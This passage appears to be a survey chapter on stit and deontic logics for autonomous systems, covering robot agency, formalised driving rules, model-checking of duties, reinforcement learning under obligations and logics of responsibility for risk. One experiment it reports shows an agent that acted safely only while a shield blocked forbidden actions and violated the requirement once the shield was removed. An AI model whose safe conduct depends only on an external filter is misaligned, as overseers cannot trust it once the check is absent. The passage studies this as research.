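The crate example assumes that the robot has three options at the foot of the ramp. But the robot runs a program, and if the program and the sensor readings determine which command it issues, it can do only one thing. Engineers therefore have to decide what counts as a machine's choices before they can use stit to state what it must do.

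### Whether a programmed machine chooses

Belnap distinguished agency from the "action" of computer programs and starter motors. On his theory, an agent needs real alternatives, and a robot whose program leaves it only one option has none. Such a robot sees to nothing in the deliberative sense, so we should look for the agents among the people who built it, programmed it and sent it to the ramp.

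*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) takes an engineering approach instead, treating the tree as the result of running a non-deterministic automaton. Such an automaton lists a system's states, the actions available in each state, and the states to which each action may lead. A choice is then an option that the model leaves open. A model of the robot can leave three options open because it describes the wheels, the motors and the ramp, but not the controller that will select a speed. Adding the finished controller leaves only one option in each state.

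On this reading, "the robot sees to it that the crate stays intact" means that the command it issues rules out a breakage and some other command could have led to one. Engineers can establish this whatever they think about free will. By doing so, they learn what difference the controller makes, which they need to know when they design it.

The legal theorist Jaap Hage argues for treating humans and autonomous systems alike. Human acts have causes too, and we still hold people responsible, so a machine can't be exempt merely because something caused it to act as it did. This is a good reply to anyone who excuses a robot only because its program determines what it does. Belnap could accept the comparison, since in his theory a person in a deterministic world has no real choices either. But the comparison doesn't show that a particular robot is enough like a person in other ways, such as being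 able to explain what it did.

### Driving rules in stit form

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply the engineers' reading to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Intel's Mobileye division. The designers claim that there would be no accidents if every car followed these rules. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalise four of them, which forbid hitting anyone from behind, cutting in recklessly, taking the right of way unless others give it, and waiting forever for a perfect gap before changing lanes. They leave out two others, about limited visibility and avoidable accidents, which they consider too vague.

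Engineers usually write requirements in temporal logic, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". These requirements describe what a car will do, so once a car has left its lane, "always in lane" is false and doesn't specify what the car should do next. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore use Horty's dominance ought, on which an agent's duties are whatever all its undominated options guarantee. Suppose a car is behind a slower one, and every history on which it stays there is better than every history on which it pulls out into the opposite lane. Then it ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, the best histories still open are those on which it returns to its lane, so it now ought to return, and the designer doesn't have to write a separate rule for this case.

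Let O<sub>a</sub>A mean "a ought to see to it that A", and let H be "a hits the car in front". The obvious version of the first rule is O<sub>a</sub>¬H. But a collision may already be unavoidable through no fault of a's, and then no controller could meet the requirement. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prefer a duty to refrain:

O<sub>a</sub>¬[a dstit: H]

If H is settled, a does not deliberatively see to it, so a meets this duty automatically.

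Unfortunately, the new formula also permits tailgating. A car that follows too closely doesn't guarantee a collision, because the car in front may never brake. It therefore doesn't see to H, and it meets the duty even if it runs into the car in front. The weaker of the two prohibitions on breaking the crate had the same fault, since it let the robot cross fast. It would be better to keep the strong duty and restrict it to collisions that the car can avoid:

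◇[a]¬H → O<sub>a</sub>¬H

This means that if a has an option that rules out a collision, a ought to rule one out. The duty does not apply when a collision is unavoidable, but it still forbids tailgating.

The right-of-way rule was harder to formalise. In the first version, each car ought to see to it that either it doesn't proceed or all the others give way to it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas state a theorem that if an agent ought to see to "A or B", and A is bound to be false, then it ought to see to B. So a car that slides on a wet road and can't help proceeding into a junction ought to see to it that all the others give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this unreasonable because the car can't control the others.

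They replace the rule with two duties. The cars as a group ought to grant the right of way to one of them, and each car ought to see to it that it never proceeds without having been granted it. This correctly assigns the granting to the group, but it doesn't help the sliding car. That car's duty still amounts to "I have been granted the right of way or I do not proceed". The second half is bound to be false because the car can't stop, so by the same theorem the car ought to see to it that it has been granted the right of way. This rule also needs an exception for cars that can't stop.

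Under the lane-changing rule, a car that wants to change lanes ought to refrain from seeing to it that it waits for the right of way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas state, without giving the proof, that a car can have both this duty and the right-of-way duty in the same model if each of its best options includes a history on which it later proceeds without the right of way. That seems to conflict with their definition, on which an agent has a duty to bring about an outcome only if that outcome holds on every history in its best options.

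Their main criticism of RSS concerns accidents between other cars. RSS makes a car responsible only for avoiding accidents in which it is involved itself. But a driver who keeps braking can lead the car behind to brake too, and a third car to run into that one. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue as follows:

1. RSS allows a car to refrain from refraining from seeing to an accident between two others.
2. Refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it.
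3. So RSS allows a car to see to such an accident.

The rules do have a gap, but the formula doesn't fit the example. Repeated braking doesn't guarantee a collision, so the driver who brakes doesn't see to the accident in the deliberative sense. A relation based on raising the chance of an accident would describe the driver's part better.

### Checking a duty by machine

To check duties automatically, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a number to each transition of the automaton, and a rule for combining the numbers along a run into a value for the whole run. For a car, the numbers might be times to collision, and the value of a run might be the shortest of them. The algorithm then tests whether an agent has a given duty in the starting state:

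1. For each option, find the lowest and highest values of the runs that begin with it.
2. Discard an option if the lowest value of some other option is above its highest.
3. For each remaining option, use an ordinary temporal-logic checker to test whether every run that begins with it meets the requirement. If the requirement is a deliberative stit sentence, also test whether the outcome was avoidable.
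4. The agent has the duty if all the remaining options pass.

If a delivered crate is again worth 10, a crate left intact at the foot of the ramp 5, and a broken one 0, the algorithm discards no options. Some runs that begin with a crossing end with the crate broken, so the robot has no duty to keep it intact. If the values instead reflect the site's rule about waiting at a wet ramp, waiting is the only option left and the robot has that duty. An engineer can use the check to find out whether the chosen values produce the intended duties.

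For a single agent, step 2 agrees with Horty's definition. With several agents, it can miss a duty. In the example of the two gamblers, Nikolai's possible winnings from heads and from tails overlap, so the algorithm keeps both options, although by Horty's definition he ought to lay heads.

The running time of the temporal checks grows linearly with the size of the automaton and exponentially with the length of the requirement. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove the algorithm correct but don't report running it on a model of a vehicle.

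### Rewards and learned strategies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) adapt their logic to such models by using expected value instead of dominance to rank options.

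This changes the result for the crate. With the values 10, 5 and 0, crossing fast has an expected value of 8, crossing slowly 9.5 and waiting 5. The robot therefore ought to cross slowly. If a broken crate is valued at −100 instead of 0, the expected values become −12, 4.5 and 5, so the robot ought to wait.

Requirements in the new logic can include probabilities, and duties can concern whole strategies. An agent has a strategic duty to see to A if A holds on every history that its best strategies allow. In the main example, a drone carries biohazardous material across a windy city to a hospital. Each move has a 0.7 chance of going as intended. The drone gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 on every other square, so the strategy with the highest reward takes the shortest route, which almost always passes over a playground. The designers want the drone to have at least a 0.75 chance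 of avoiding the playground.

By definition, the drone has no such duty, because its best strategy doesn't meet the requirement. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave the reward as it is and change the strategy in small steps. When the chance of avoiding the playground is below 0.75, they adjust the strategy to raise that chance, and otherwise to raise the expected reward. The drone ends up close to the required 0.75, and its expected reward falls from 142 to about 120.

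The drone now does what its designers want, but under the logic it still has no duty to do so, because nobody has changed the values from which its duties follow. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discuss this difficulty and suppose that the duty comes from a second, implicit reward. But to decide which histories should score highly on that reward, we might need a logical formula for the duty. As they recognise, this circularity undermines the idea that obligations come from utilities.

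Makarova and Abbas also give a method for learning under a constraint. It starts from a strategy that meets the requirement and changes the action in one state at a time, if the change raises the expected reward and still meets the requirement. They prove that the method ends with a strategy that no single permitted change can improve, though a better one may exist. They tried it on models with four and six states. On the hardest task, even with some random exploration, it found the best strategy in at most 42 runs out of 100. They point out that their main theorem doesn't use the purely stit part of the logic. They also treat all other agents as part of chance, so the method can't divide an outcome among several agents.

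In one of the 2024 experiments, an agent explored randomly generated grids behind a shield, a filter that blocks forbidden actions. When it learned only from the reward, it never took a forbidden action during training, but with the shield removed, its strategy met the requirement with an average probability below 0.2. Its safe conduct during training was therefore due to the shield rather than to anything it had learned.

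### Duties that last or begin later

*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* avoids the circularity about rewards by listing the permitted actions directly. An interpreted system gives each history a state at every tick of a clock. Computer scientists also use these models to study knowledge in distributed systems, but this logic has no operator for knowledge. At each tick, every agent has at least one permitted action, and O<sub>a</sub>A is true if all of agent a's permitted actions guarantee A. No agent's action at a tick changes what is permitted at that tick.

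The logic can express a legal power, which is the ability to change what people owe each other. Suppose b offers to sell a phone to a. Let P be "a pays", T "b hands over the phone", and X "at the next tick". Then a has this power:

◇[a]X(O<sub>a</sub>[a]P ∧ O<sub>b</sub>[b]T)

By accepting the offer, buyer a can see to it that, at the next tick, a ought to pay and seller b ought to hand over the phone. A foreman who can order a robot to keep a crate intact has the same kind of power. His order guarantees that the robot will have this duty at the next tick, but not that it will fulfil it.

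We can also use "until" to describe duties that last, such as a borrower's duty to pay interest until the loan is repaid. In this logic, "A until B" implies that B will happen at some time, so "the robot ought to wait until the ramp is dry" is false if the ramp never dries, even though we would want the robot to keep waiting. To cover that case, we have to add "or the robot ought to wait forever".

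The paper gives a complete set of axioms and proves that the logic is decidable. In principle, a program could check whether a list of duties is consistent before anyone builds the machine. This may take too long in practice, since for a closely related logic the worst-case time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Checking a formula against a single given model is usually much easier.

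### Finding the agents who took a risk

After an accident, we need to trace the outcome back to the agents. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) gives a logic for assigning responsibility that doesn't require the harm to have happened. It shares stit logic's idea of what an action guarantees, but it isn't a stit logic because it names actions explicitly.

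Each state in their models records the chance that the last move would lead to a given result. So if the robot crosses fast and the crate arrives whole, the final state still records a 0.2 chance of breakage. The language has operators for this chance, for what each agent knows, for what holds after an action, and for what was true one step ago. A group can be responsible in four ways:

- Harm: the harm happened, and the group knew of a joint action that would have prevented it.
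- Threshold: the risk was above a fixed limit, and the group knew how to keep it within that limit.
- Safest option: the group knew how to make the risk lower than it did.
- Increase: the risk is higher than it was one step earlier, and the group knew how to avoid raising it.

In each case, no smaller group could have done the same. "Knew" means that every member knew which action would work, not just that some action would.

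Gladyshev and colleagues use two examples to show why a single definition isn't enough. In the first, a medical adviser chooses among three treatments that leave the patient with a 0.55, 0.3 or 0.1 chance of dying. Without treatment, the chance is 0.6. None of the treatments is certain to save the patient, so under the first definition the adviser is never responsible. Under the third, it is responsible if it chooses either of the two worse treatments. But the third definition is too strict for the second example, a car on a motorway. The car could reduce its risk to zero by stopping at a parking lot, so it would be responsible just for maintaining its speed. Under the fourth definition, it is responsible only if it speeds up.

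For the crate, suppose that the robot knows the chances, that it was standing still one step earlier, and that the limit is 0.1:

| Definition | Crosses fast, crate intact | Crosses fast, crate broken | Crosses slowly, crate intact | Crosses slowly, crate broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harm | no | yes | no | yes |
| threshold | yes | yes | no | no |
| safest option | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| increase | yes | yes | yes | yes |

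The threshold definition is the only one that separates the two speeds, but somebody has to choose the limit. Gladyshev and colleagues object that laws against endangering people usually don't specify one. Their definition of increased risk has a worse problem, because it compares the risk at each step with the risk at the previous one. A robot that crosses fast with one crate after another is therefore responsible for increasing the risk only the first time. Comparing the crossing with a normal level of risk would be better, although someone would have to say what is normal.

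The logic has a complete set of axioms, and its satisfiability problem is decidable. Checking a formula takes time proportional to the model's size times the formula's length, but this can still be slow because the formula can be very long. To show that a group of ten is minimal, we have to rule out 1,022 smaller groups, and for each one the formula lists all the joint actions that group could have taken. The definitions also cover only a fixed number of steps, so they can't express "at some earlier time, the group could have prevented this".

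### What engineers have checked

In 2014 Sergot knew of very few actual applications of stit. Algorithms and some working software now exist, but in all the studies described here, researchers ran them on models, not on machines in service.

The largest of these models, from the 2024 paper by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, describes a cart that must move back and forth to keep a pole upright. It has 50,000 states, 15 actions in each and over three million transitions. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested 20 requirements on an ordinary computer. For the seven whose times they list, the program took 21 to 25 seconds to decide whether the cart had a strategic duty, and 47 to 63 seconds to decide whether it had a strategy that would meet the requirement. To check a duty, the program finds the best strategy, deletes every transition that strategy doesn't use, and passes the rest to Storm, an existing checker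 for probabilistic models. If several strategies are equally good, the program picks one, so it can report a duty that another of them would fail to meet. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that it could be made to test them all.

The cart also shows how far these methods can handle learned systems. Its position and the angle of the pole vary continuously, so there is no ready-made list of states. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas approximated the cart with a table built from recordings of a controller that acted at random. Their proofs about the table hold for the cart only as far as the table is accurate. This approach suits machines whose actions we can reduce to a list, such as pushes of different strengths. It is much harder to apply to a machine that can combine its actions into plans that nobody anticipated. An option missing from the model can reverse a verdict, as when the robot could have met the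 ramp at a safe angle that the model did not include.

Other work provides foundations for tools that don't exist yet. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen hope that logics like theirs, in which duties depend on an agent's beliefs, will help people test the ethical behaviour of AI by theorem-proving and model-checking. They report that their logic is decidable, as such tests would require.

Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, survey ways of modelling who is responsible for what an AI system does. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction where a pedestrian, Alice, is in the road. The red car can see her, but a building hides her from the blue car. Both cars drive on, and one of them hits her. A measure based only on causal models gives each car half the responsibility, regardless of what it knew. If we take knowledge into account, the cars share responsibility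 only if the red car warned the blue one. If the red car gave no warning and then hit Alice, it alone is responsible.

The survey finds that existing models deal with knowledge but leave out norms and motives. It matters, for example, whether the law allowed the blue car to leave the road to avoid Alice, and whether the car was designed to put its passengers first. Ramírez Abarca's 2023 logic includes duty and intention as well as knowledge, but it treats every known and unavoidable side effect as intended. The interpreted-systems logic covers duties that change over time. Neither logic gives a rule for cases where two norms conflict, a problem that the survey also raises.

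Another gap is how to divide a group's responsibility among its members. Mu and Najib assign each member a share when outcomes depend on chance, but the shares don't reflect what each agent knew. The survey also suggests using degrees of blame as rewards in reinforcement learning. Makarova and Abbas instead keep the requirement separate from the reward. This seems safer, because a program that only loses points for blame may still violate the requirement when the reward is large enough.

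Dastani and Yazdanpanah also ask whether a car could be excused because hitting Alice was the most rational choice given its preferences. In the logic of expected value, an agent that acts optimally always does what it ought to do. If the car's values ranked a short journey above Alice's safety, the check would find no breach of duty, and the engineers who chose those values would have to explain them.
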